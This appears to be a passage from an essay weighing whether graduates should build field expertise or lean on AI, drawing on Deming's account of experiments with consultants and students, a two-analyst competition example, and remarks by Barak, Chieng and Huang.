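In the Kenyan trial, results seemed to depend on knowing the business, not on asking AI better questions. Deming (2026), in *Using generative AI to learn is like Odysseus untying himself*, describes an experiment that favours AI. Researchers gave nearly a thousand Boston Consulting Group consultants coding and data science tasks that were new to them. Those with ChatGPT came close to the standard of the firm's own data scientists, so Barak is right that AI can sometimes stand in for experience.

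But when the same consultants answered data science questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than consultants who had never had it. Deming compares AI to an exoskeleton, a powered suit that makes you stronger only while you wear it. The researchers had also chosen the tasks and knew what a good answer looked like. An employee whose boss asks for "something on why sales are down" has to work out both.

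Neither experiment directly compared the value of knowing a field with the value of knowing how to use AI. To do that, researchers would need to recruit experts and beginners in one field, train half of each group to use AI, and see whether expertise or training mattered more. Until someone does, it is safer for graduates to put most of their effort into their field, because it takes years to learn and they need to know it to notice a bad answer.

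The experiments on learning suggest that graduates can learn their field while using AI, provided that AI doesn't do the work that teaches them. Deming worries about students' self-control. He compares them to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Students may also not notice when AI harms their learning. In the Turkish experiment, those who had used plain GPT-4 thought they had done about as well on the exam as those without AI, but they had done worse.

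This is the best argument against telling beginners to use AI as much as they can. A university can use supervised exams to limit its students' reliance on AI, but graduates have to set those limits themselves. Deming cites one hopeful study, of a tutoring program that offers AI help only after the student has submitted an answer. He also describes an older experiment in which researchers switched off the autopilot in a flight simulator. Pilots who had stayed alert while it was on mostly coped, but those who had been daydreaming did very badly.

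### Can one graduate refuse?

Suppose two junior analysts are competing for a promotion, and AI would save each of them five hours a week. If only one uses it, she gets ahead, but if both do, their employer gets more work and neither gains on the other. Each has a reason to use AI whatever the other does, even if both would rather work without it.

This is a good reply to anyone who hears "destroy AI" as advice to abstain, and Chieng partly agrees, since he assumes in his escape velocity remark that some people will gain from AI. But the example depends on the time saving being real, and it leaves out what the analysts might have learned in those five hours. Refusing to use AI also doesn't seem unusual yet, since Bick and colleagues found that fewer than half of workers use it in most occupations and tasks. A graduate can also refuse selectively, by writing their own analysis and letting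 AI format the charts.

The example of the two analysts also shows why career advice can't settle whether society should restrain AI. If each person loses by stopping alone, only a rule that binds everyone will help, and whether that rule would be wise is a separate question. Someone could master AI and still vote to restrict it, or never use it and still oppose any restriction. Chieng raised the idea of restraining AI only through his *Terminator* plan, which isn't a serious policy proposal.

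Barak tells graduates who oppose the deployment of AI to use it to advance their case, and he thinks the danger of AI concentrating power gets too little attention. A commenter on his blog who goes by Huck objected that if people can no longer do anything except prompt AI, they will believe whatever the models produce or their makers say. He also thought real expertise in computer science would give students a much better chance of getting a job.

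Huang argued at Carnegie Mellon that societies that retreat from technology don't stop progress and only give up the chance to shape it and benefit from it. He also asked policymakers for guardrails. His argument has some force against one country stopping alone, but it doesn't address an agreement among many countries. Huang also has a financial interest in AI because his company sells the chips it runs on.

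Barak's title, *AI is a Meteor. Don't be a Dinosaur*, has a similar gap, because people decide whether to build more powerful AI, whereas dinosaurs had no say in the meteor. One reader of the copy on the forum LessWrong ignored the career advice and asked whether we could deflect the meteor.
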